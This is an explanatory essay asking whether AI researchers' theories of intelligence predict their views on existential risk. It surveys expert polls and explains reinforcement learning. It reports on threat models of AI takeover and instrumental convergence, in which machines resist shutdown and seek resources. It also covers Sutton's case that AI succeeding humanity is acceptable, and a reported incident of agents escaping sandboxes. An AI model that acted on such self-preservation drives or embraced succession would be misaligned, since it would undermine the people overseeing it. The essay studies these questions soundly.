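# Do researchers' theories of intelligence predict their views on AI risk?

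## Theories of intelligence, attitudes to risk, and what would link them

The prominent artificial intelligence (AI) researchers Stuart Russell and Richard Sutton define intelligence in nearly the same way, as the ability to achieve goals. Russell warns that machines with enough of this ability could take control and wreck human civilisation, while Sutton expects such machines to become humanity's successors and encourages people to view this positively.

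AI researchers have argued about the nature of intelligence since the field began in the 1950s. More recently, they have also argued publicly about existential risk from AI, which is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. The question is whether a researcher's theory of intelligence, meaning their view of what intelligence consists of and what a system needs in order to have it, predicts their view of this risk.

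Experts disagree widely about the risk from AI. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, reproduces a Wikipedia list of experts' estimates of the chance that humanity goes extinct after losing control of superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in almost every intellectual field. Yann LeCun puts the chance at 0% and Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, although they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the problem for longer than almost anyone, puts it above 95%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says 10 to 25%, but his figure includes deliberate misuse, so the estimates on the list don't all cover the same risk.

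### Five theories of intelligence

Sutton's theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he described life as a stream of sensation, action and reward, and intelligence as changing the actions to increase the reward. On this view, a system without goals is not intelligent.

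Other researchers defend the embodiment thesis, the claim that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts in the world. In its weaker form, the thesis is that a machine will learn what "heavy" or "slippery" means far more readily by lifting and dropping things than by reading about them. Someone who accepts this will want engineers to train machines differently. In its strongest form, the thesis is that thinking is partly a bodily activity, and that software without a body could never be intelligent, however much text it was trained on. If so, a good part of the industry is attempting something impossible.

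LeCun considers prediction central to intelligence. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that will follow. A machine with a world model can plan by trying out actions in the model before taking them in the world. LeCun thinks that large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, lack this ability. These networks first learn to predict text, and usually train further on human feedback and reward. Patel suggested to Sutton that they must have built good world models to predict so much text so well. Sutton replied that they can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. So people who agree that intelligence needs a world model can still disagree about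 whether today's systems have one.

A fourth theory identifies intelligence with general problem-solving ability. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that machines would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes general-purpose AI as a system that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where people can. This is close to what most people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Russell does not think generality is a single scale, though. Search engines, for example, have excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of chess programs.

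Another view is that intelligence is largely a social and cultural product. Patel outlined a version of it from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody dropped into the Arctic could work out from scratch how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat without getting poisoned. People copy their elders and make small changes, and the knowledge builds up over many generations. For AI, this could mean either that a brilliant machine on its own would get much less far than its raw ability suggests, or that a machine that has read most of what humanity ever wrote has already taken in a large share of what makes people clever.

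Many researchers combine these theories. Sutton told Patel that Henrich is right about the seals, but that culture is still a small addition to trial and error and learning to predict. LeCun wants world models that learn from video, audio and other sensory data, which takes him some way towards the embodiment thesis. Russell defines intelligence as achieving goals and is also interested in generality. The theories are easy to combine because they mostly answer different questions. "The ability to achieve goals" is a claim about what intelligence is, reward and culture are accounts of where it comes from, and a world model is one component of an intelligent system. These combinations make it hard to sort researchers into five groups and count how many in each are worried about AI risk.

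### How likely, and how bad

Attitudes to AI risk involve two separate questions: how likely people are to lose control to AI, and whether that would be bad. A risk optimist thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, and a risk pessimist thinks one is likely enough to demand major precautions. A successionist thinks it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Because these labels mix the two questions, they don't form a single scale.

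Sutton's argument for succession illustrates the difference. He claims that no government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession, either to AI or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable.

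A pessimist could agree with nearly all of that. Russell describes the problem similarly in *If We Succeed*, saying that intelligence gives people power over the world and other species, that people will build machines more intelligent than they are, and that they will then have to keep power forever over things far more powerful than themselves. In a February 2026 interview that appears in The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026), he spoke of AI systems taking control, with human civilisation as "collateral damage". Sutton, considering much the same prospect, told Patel that people can choose to see the machines as offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified.

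The two do not match perfectly. Sutton allows that succession could go badly, and Russell thinks that designing machines differently could keep people in charge. But a successionist could accept all of a pessimist's probabilities and differ only in the answer to the second question. The writer David Price first came across this position in a post by Sutton on X, and later described it in a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* recounts that Price was used to thinking of AI leaders as optimists or doomers, and had now met a third type, who wanted to know what the big deal was.

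Optimists and pessimists, by contrast, mostly disagree about likelihood. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk to find where the reasoning split. About 40% of the basic disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They differ over how suddenly AI will become powerful and whether people could recover from its failures.

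Those figures leave only about 4% for disputes over definitions, but theories of intelligence could still matter, because they can also make claims about causes. "A machine without a body will never acquire common sense" is one such claim, and a dispute over it would count among the 40%.

### Splitting the probability

The question of likelihood itself has two parts. Assume, for simplicity, that only AGI could cause the catastrophe, and fix a date, say 2050. Then:

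total risk = (chance that someone builds AGI) × (chance of catastrophe if they do)

The second factor is the conditional risk. Here are three imaginary researchers:

| Researcher | Chance of AGI | Conditional risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09, or 9% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.09, or 9% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02, or 2% |

A survey that collected only the totals would show A and B in agreement, although they agree only on the product. If AGI arrived tomorrow, the first factor would become 1 for everyone. A's estimate would rise only from 9% to 10%, while B's would rise from 9% to 45%. C, who had seemed the least worried, would also end up at 10%.

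A theory of intelligence that only makes AGI look distant lowers the first factor but does not change the second. LeCun told the audience at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. That is a reason to expect AGI later, but not a reason to expect it to be safe.

One of LeCun's arguments about the second factor draws on the theory. LeCun says that a system that acts without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous", so a world model should make it safer. This argument has some force for accidents but much less for a machine with a harmful goal, since good predictions would help that machine reach the goal. LeCun's other arguments depend little on any theory of intelligence. In the podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, LeCun said that superintelligence will emerge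 gradually, that breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that people's own AI assistants will block manipulative AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about recent incidents in which AI agents went rogue, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed badly designed "sandboxes", the sealed-off environments meant to contain the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable".

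A researcher can also be doubtful about the first factor and alarmed about the second. In a 2022 essay, Russell wrote that it was overly optimistic to expect general-purpose AI from more data and computing power alone, and quoted a 1977 guess by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". In the same essay he called it "almost inevitable" that machines would take control if researchers kept building them in the usual way, to pursue fixed objectives. He has since come to see the danger as much closer. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels quotes him on a transition after which capable systems achieve their objectives whether or not those match what people want.

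The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for years, states its views on conditional risk and timing separately. *The Problem* (2024) gives its researchers' view that smarter-than-human AI will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe" if it comes this decade. The researchers say separately that they would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

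The doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe divide along similar lines. Followers of the "dominance" and "extinction" doctrines both expect superintelligence soon but disagree about whether its makers can control it. Followers of the "replacement" doctrine, which is unrelated to successionism despite its name, expect AI to take over much human work without ever becoming powerful enough to end civilisation.

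### From intelligence to danger

Why would anyone think the conditional risk high? Much of the case rests on two claims about goals.

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, if a programmer reversed the scoring in a chess program that beats every human player, the same search would look just as skilfully for the quickest way to lose. Russell's definition of intelligence assumes something similar, and he traces it back to Aristotle, who wrote that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means". The thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, not that intelligent machines will have bad ones.

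Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A machine that grows wheat and a machine that proves theorems will both do better with more electricity, and both will fail if someone turns them off. Neither needs to be conscious or to dislike people for this to be true. Russell expects that sufficiently capable machines could take "preemptive steps" to ensure they reach their objectives, though researchers disagree about how strongly real systems would show such tendencies.

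Both claims are about systems that have goals, so a researcher's theory of intelligence could affect how widely they think the claims apply. If Sutton is right that intelligence requires goals, the claims could apply to every intelligent machine. But a machine might understand a great deal without having goals if intelligence is prediction. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) base a proposal on that possibility in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They distinguish understanding the world from agency, the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and attribute the danger to agency. Their "Scientist AI" would explain events and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own.

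Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, has warned about machines with their own "preservation goals" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). The same distinction between understanding and agency supports both his warning and his proposed remedy, so it would be hard to infer how worried he is from the theory alone.

### Three kinds of link

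If researchers who hold some theory X turn out to share an attitude Y towards risk, saying that X and Y are linked could mean three different things.

A statistical link between two beliefs means that people who hold one also tend to hold the other. To find one, a researcher has to ask many people about both beliefs and calculate a correlation coefficient, which measures, from -1 to +1, how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together. Examples of famous people can't establish a link, because people often become famous in this debate for holding unusually strong views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who expect future AIs to be tools without goals also tend to call the risks overstated.

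A causal link would mean that holding a particular theory of intelligence leads people to a particular view of AI risk. A correlation is weak evidence for this, because both beliefs might come from a person's training, employer or friends. The influence might also run the other way, if someone who finds talk of extinction silly is drawn to whichever theory makes AGI look far off. The best evidence would be an experiment that changed the theory of intelligence held by a random half of a group and then checked whether their views on risk changed too. Field did give participants randomly assigned readings, and their views hardly shifted, but the readings were mostly about the dangers of technology and none was chosen to change anyone's theory of intelligence. Case histories can help, especially when a person changes their theory first and their view of risk soon afterwards. People's accounts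 of their own reasons deserve some caution because, as Koçak and colleagues point out, the reasoning a speaker expresses need not be the private reasoning that produced the opinion.

A logical link means that X is a good reason for Y, and no survey or experiment can establish that. Someone has to write out the argument and look for missing premises. These are common. In 76% of the conclusions that Koçak and colleagues extracted, the argument relied on at least one premise the speaker had not stated. Consider the argument that intelligence needs a body, that software has no body, and that AI is therefore no threat to humanity. It also needs the premises that nobody will connect the software to a robot and that software without true intelligence cannot do catastrophic harm. Someone who fully accepts that intelligence needs a body could still reject both.

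## What expert surveys have found

Researchers who survey AI experts usually ask when AGI will arrive and how well things will go afterwards, but not what intelligence is. A few have asked closely related questions about which methods will lead to AGI or what today's systems can do.

### Which approaches will get there

Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe the most direct test in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people to fill in a short questionnaire, and 170 did. The questionnaire was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches might contribute the most to building one, and respondents could choose any number of 17 options. Cognitive science came top with 47.9%, while artificial neural networks got 39.6%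 and embodied systems 34.9%. Only 4.1% chose robotics, so most of those who chose embodied systems apparently did not think that building robots was the way to achieve embodiment.

Müller and Bostrom included this question partly to see whether people who favoured a particular approach would also make particular predictions. They found no "relevant correlations" with the later answers, which included the chance of a catastrophic outcome, so theories of intelligence appeared not to predict views of risk. But the one example they give is about timing. People who thought embodied systems were crucial might have expected the machines to arrive later, but they did not. Müller and Bostrom published no correlation coefficients and did not say how large a correlation had to be to count as relevant.

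A tick on this list is also a poor measure of a respondent's theory of intelligence, because someone could tick "faster computing hardware" whether they think intelligence is prediction, think it is problem-solving, or have no particular theory. Some respondents may not have taken the list very literally. About 30 chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven ticked "never" when asked for the year by which such a machine would have a 50% chance of existing.

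### How large a link could go unnoticed

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a link that really exists. Researchers usually want this chance to be at least 80%, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no link. With *n* people, the smallest correlation *r* that meets both standards is roughly the one for which

arctanh(*r*) = 2.8 / √(*n* − 3)

The 2.8 is 1.96 (for the 5% standard) plus 0.84 (for the 80% standard). For Müller and Bostrom's 170 people, the right-hand side is 2.8 / √167, or 0.217. The arctanh function hardly changes small numbers, so *r* is almost the same, about 0.21. For the 111 people in Field's survey, *r* is about 0.26.

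If people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a correlation of 0.21 would mean a gap of about 9 points between the average estimates of those who ticked embodied systems and those who did not (say, 12% and 21%). A survey of this size would detect a gap that large four times out of five, but would usually miss one half as big.

Crude survey questions make correlations look weaker than they are. If the boxes respondents ticked captured only half of the real variation in their theories, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.30 × √0.5, or about 0.21. Müller and Bostrom's result is therefore evidence against a strong link between favoured approaches and later predictions, but only weak evidence about whether a modest link exists.

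### Four groups of experts

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups and reported each group's answers. They told all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, then asked how likely it was that its long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The answers are therefore estimates of the risk conditional on such intelligence existing.

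| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of the machine | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

Participants in that conference (the first row) put the chance of catastrophe at more than twice the figure that the most-cited authors gave. Timing does not explain the difference, because the two groups' median dates are only two years apart. The result is surprising because, according to Müller and Bostrom, the participants were mostly theorists and often critical of grand claims for easy progress in AI. One keynote speaker was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1970s that computers lack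 the bodily know-how on which human intelligence depends. People who doubt that AI will advance easily can still think it would be dangerous if it did.

The most worried group held nearly the opposite view of the field. People who attend AGI conferences think researchers should aim directly at general intelligence, and most of them do technical work. Müller and Bostrom nonetheless class both worried groups as "theoretical" and the other two as "technical". A simpler explanation for the groups' worry is that both had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, including one on the risks of AGI. Bostrom was writing a book about superintelligence at the time. People interested in such dangers are more likely to attend these conferences, whatever they think intelligence is.

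The groups also chose much the same approaches, despite their different levels of worry. The one significant exception was whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), which was chosen by 46% of the AGI group and none of the most-cited authors. If researchers' favoured approaches shaped their views of risk, one would expect more exceptions. The overall figure of 18% also deserves some caution, because the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies. It would fall to 14% if each group had equal weight.

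Dreyfus refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and wrote that "any discussion of imminent super–intelligence is misguided". Müller and Bostrom quote him because they worried that people who think like this would not reply. Their absence is a worse problem for anyone looking for correlations, because Dreyfus had both a definite theory of intelligence and a dismissive view of superintelligence, which is exactly the pairing that would produce a link. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied, but only three responded, too few to tell whether the rest thought differently.

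### Two conference polls

Two earlier polls had more pointed questions and far fewer respondents. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence. They asked how similar the first human-level AI would be to the human brain. Of the 32 who answered, eight expected it to be extremely close to biology, 12 expected it to be substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected it to be completely artificial. They also asked how likely each of five outcomes was, from extremely good to extremely bad.

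This pairing of questions is better than most later surveys offer, but the sample was only 35 people. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated 120 correlations, of which about six would look significant by chance, so they applied a much stricter threshold. Three correlations passed, including one of 0.8 between expecting human-level AI later and expecting its effects to be neutral. None of the three linked resemblance to a brain with the outcome. However, with so few people and such a strict threshold, only a correlation above about 0.55 could have passed, and correlations between opinions are rarely that strong.

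The other poll covered 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, asked them whether the first AGIs would have bodies. The choices were a physical, virtual or minimal body, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014). A few people were "highly bullish" on robotics as the path to AGI, while the rest thought it probably unnecessary. The poll also covered how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AI able to pass for human in conversation. Four people put the chance above 60%, whichever of them built it.

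Goertzel and colleagues do not say in their summary whether the robotics enthusiasts were among those four. Even if they all were, a sample of 21 could detect only correlations of about 0.58 or more. Most of the group would also have been hard to assign to a single theory. The full paper, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), reports that a majority preferred to integrate several approaches rather than centre on one technique.

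### Do language models understand?

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked a question much closer to the current argument. In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT launched, they surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from. They analysed answers from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

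One statement was that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 51% of respondents agreed. Another statement made the same claim about a model that also learned from other sources, such as images or data from sensors and motors, and 67% agreed. The difference suggests that about one researcher in six holds a mild version of the embodiment thesis, in which understanding requires learning from something besides text.

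People who thought text-only models could understand language were more likely to see recent work as a significant step towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42). They were also more likely to think that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field (0.30), and less likely to think that some of those problems would require explicit linguistic structure, such as grammars (−0.38). The link between views on language understanding and on progress towards AGI is the clearest positive result from any of these surveys, because it shows a view about what intelligence requires predicting a view about how far AI had come.

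It is much less clear that belief in understanding predicted a view about danger. Michael and colleagues asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. They then listed the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the questionnaire. The weakest correlations on the list are 0.28, and the statement about catastrophe does not appear there. Its correlations with belief in understanding and with the statements about scaling and linguistic structure must therefore each be between about −0.28 and 0.28.

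A correlation of 0.28 would still matter. For example, it could mean that 49% of respondents who think language models can understand find a catastrophe plausible, compared with 23% of those who don't. The list rules out a much stronger correlation, but the true correlation could be zero.

Two known correlations don't show whether belief in understanding goes with finding a catastrophe plausible. Belief in understanding has a correlation of 0.42 with seeing progress towards AGI, and Michael and colleagues report that seeing such progress goes with finding a catastrophe plausible. Suppose the second correlation were 0.3. If belief in understanding and finding a catastrophe plausible were connected only through seeing progress, their correlation would be 0.42 × 0.3, or about 0.13. If they were connected in other ways too, it could be far higher, or as low as −0.74.

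There is some evidence of the opposite connection. Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for sets of answers that tend to vary together. The largest set, which they call "scaling maximalism", combined belief in understanding with approval of the focus on ever bigger models. The statement about catastrophe was not among that set's five strongest members, but it was a strong member of a set they call "deep learning pessimism", along with the views that research on explaining AI systems was on the wrong track, that most NLP research had dubious scientific value, and that the field would not do the world good in future.

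These people might be worried because they think poorly of the technology. Putting a system in charge of something important is reckless if nobody can explain what it is doing, and could end badly even if the system is not brilliant. One respondent to Field's survey, for example, wrote that neural networks could never produce AGI but that people could certainly deploy them in the wrong places, such as in direct control of a vehicle. Someone with this worry could fully agree with the statement about catastrophe, because it did not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control.

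However, the pattern is weak. Deep learning pessimism accounted for only 5.2% of the variation in the answers and scaling maximalism for 11.7%, leaving most of the variation unexplained. A question outside the top five of a set may still be related to that set.

Women were less likely than men to think text-only models could understand language (37% versus 58%), but more likely than average to find a catastrophe plausible (46%). A third factor, such as trust in the technology industry, might push the two answers in opposite directions and hide a positive link between them. It could equally create a negative link that has nothing to do with theories of intelligence.

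### Tools and agents

Of these surveys, Field's seems to offer the strongest support for a link. Field asked people how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and its risks, and concluded that experts hold one of two worldviews. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to agree that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field infers that some disputes about safety come from deeper differences over what AI is.

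However, the two clusters already contain views on risk, namely "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" and the statement that researchers should be concerned. "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" is nearly a view on risk too, since anyone who believes it has little reason to fear a misbehaving machine. It is therefore unsurprising that people who think AI is easy to switch off also think the danger is exaggerated.

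The other two statements, about goals and drives, do concern the nature of future AI and bear on the dispute over whether intelligence brings goals with it. Even these are not quite theories of intelligence, because people can hold the same view for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. One person might expect AIs to be tools because intelligence doesn't require goals, and another because companies will prefer to build them that way.

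A different statement in the survey comes closer to a theory of intelligence: "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI", where ML is machine learning and AGI means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed. Here are the average answers by profession, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
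|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers have the most faith in existing methods and are by far the least inclined to call the risks overstated, but there were probably too few of them to establish a link. Every average that Field reports for them, across all nine statements, is a multiple of one seventh (for example, 3.57 is 25/7 and 1.86 is 13/7), which strongly suggests that seven people answered. The industry averages fit 14 people in the same way. Field also gives the share of respondents in each profession, and those percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111, probably because some dropped out before reaching the question.

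Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, the same one that supported Field's work. They had also chosen careers in AI risk, so their concern about it is unsurprising. Without them the pattern disappears, because academics and people in industry gave almost the same answers about existing methods and differed only slightly on whether the risks are overstated.

The link looks no stronger among individuals. Field built the two clusters from the statements with the strongest correlations, and the one about existing methods is not included. This is weak evidence, because Field also left out the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, despite calling it "highly correlated" with other beliefs. The agreement rates in the same survey give firmer evidence. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and only 27%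 agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, at least 50% must have agreed with the first statement without agreeing with the second.

However, agreeing that researchers should be concerned does not commit a respondent to much. Since 43% said catastrophic risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

Field prefers to explain scepticism by what people have read. Respondents who knew less about safety research were less worried, which might explain their opinions better than any theory of intelligence does. The evidence for this is weaker than Field claims. The conclusion describes a strong correlation, but in the results the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated is −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Of those familiar with the term, 29% expected AIs to be tools without goals, compared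 with 41% of the rest, but the first group was so small that chance could easily produce that gap. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of people familiar with that term thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

The abstract also overstates how unfamiliar these ideas were. It says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Field's table shows that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it.

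### How many researchers are worried

In 1973, the computer scientist Donald Michie reported on a poll of British and American colleagues. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial". Modern surveys are far larger, and at first sight their results contradict each other.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of over 4,000 researchers, run from University College London in mid-2024. When asked "What one thing most worries you about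 AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often.

The two results are compatible. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction this century might well worry more about fake news this year. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. A separate category for alignment and control, meaning whether AI follows human values and stays under human direction, accounted for another 4%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this category was the larger of the two. Adding the categories for superintelligent or sentient AI and for human disempowerment would bring the total to about 10% at most.

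O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole approach of Grace and colleagues. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. There is also good evidence that the wording of a question affects the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which sounds like almost the same question, and the combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap as a sign that such forecasts are fragile, and adds that experts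 have no track record of predicting AGI.

Still, asking people for their single greatest worry has its own drawback, because it reveals almost nothing about how likely they think a catastrophe is. Testing whether a theory of intelligence predicts views of risk requires estimates of that likelihood, even if the numbers are unreliable.

Researchers in both kinds of survey are hard to divide into optimists and pessimists. In Grace and colleagues' sample, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group of AI scientists, 41%, expected both high risks and high benefits. A theory of intelligence that makes AI look powerful could raise both hopes and fears, and a survey that recorded only whether people were hopeful on balance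 would then show no link between the theory and their views.

### Beliefs about progress

In the University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining the term. Of the respondents, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5% gave existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of the rest. They were much less likely than the rest to worry about hype (2% against 10%). Yet they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

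Although the difference is fivefold, 95% of those who think AGI inevitable named some other worry. The difference is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.1, which is detectable in a sample of 4,260 people but usually not in one of 170. The correlation might have been higher if O'Donovan and colleagues had asked for probabilities, because so few people named this worry that there was little variation to predict.

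A theory of intelligence can make a researcher more or less likely to believe that AGI is coming. Most researchers seem to think that current methods lack something. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers could test how much such doubts affect views on risk by asking the same people to estimate the risk under both slow and fast progress.

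For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks by then. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is far short of extinction and excludes a loss of control that kills no one.

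The experts' main reason was that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed over whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt protective measures before so many people died. These arguments concern institutions as much as minds, and someone who holds any of the theories of intelligence could accept them.

A researcher's theory of intelligence could affect their estimate of total risk just by changing how likely they think rapid progress is. Suppose two researchers both accept the median expert's figures of 2% and 10%, and that the scenarios behind those figures are the only two possible. The first thinks current methods are sound and gives rapid progress an 80% chance. The second thinks intelligence needs a body, or a world model that today's systems lack, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance.

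First researcher: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

Second researcher: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

The first researcher's estimate of the total risk is more than twice the second's, although they agree exactly about how dangerous each scenario would be. Across thousands of people, differences like this would produce a correlation between theories of intelligence and estimates of total risk. But whatever either researcher believed about progress, their estimate would stay between 2% and 10%. Yann LeCun's 0% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 95% are much further apart than that, even though both were estimating the chance of something worse, so most of the gap must come from disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI would be once it existed.

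## Intelligence as learning from reward and experience

Many of the best-known arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous are about what a machine might do to get more reward. Among people who think intelligence consists of learning from reward, some find these arguments especially hard to dismiss, as their theory would suggest, but Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, does not.

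### How an agent learns from reward

An agent in reinforcement learning can be an animal, a robot or a program. It observes its situation, acts, receives a number (the reward), observes what has changed, and acts again. It tries to find a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + γ³*r*₄ + …

Here *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ is the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The expected value is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

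Suppose a squirrel can eat a nut now for a reward of 5, or bury it and eat it three steps later, when food is scarce, for a reward of 8. If γ is 0.9, burying the nut is worth 0.9³ × 8, or about 5.8, so the squirrel should bury it. If there is a 20% chance that another squirrel will steal the nut, burying it is worth 0.8 × 5.8, or about 4.7, so the squirrel should eat it now. A more patient squirrel, with a γ of 0.99, should bury it despite the risk of theft, because 0.8 × 0.99³ × 8 is about 6.2.

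A real agent has to learn these numbers, and Sutton told Patel that it needs four parts to do so. Perception keeps track of the current situation, the policy chooses actions, the value function predicts how much reward is still to come, and the transition model (a world model) predicts the result of each action.

The value function lets an agent learn from rewards that arrive late. A chess program gets its reward only at the end of the game. But if capturing a bishop raises the predicted chance of winning from 50% to 70%, that rise reinforces the capture immediately. Sutton thinks the same process keeps a start-up founder going through ten years without a payout.

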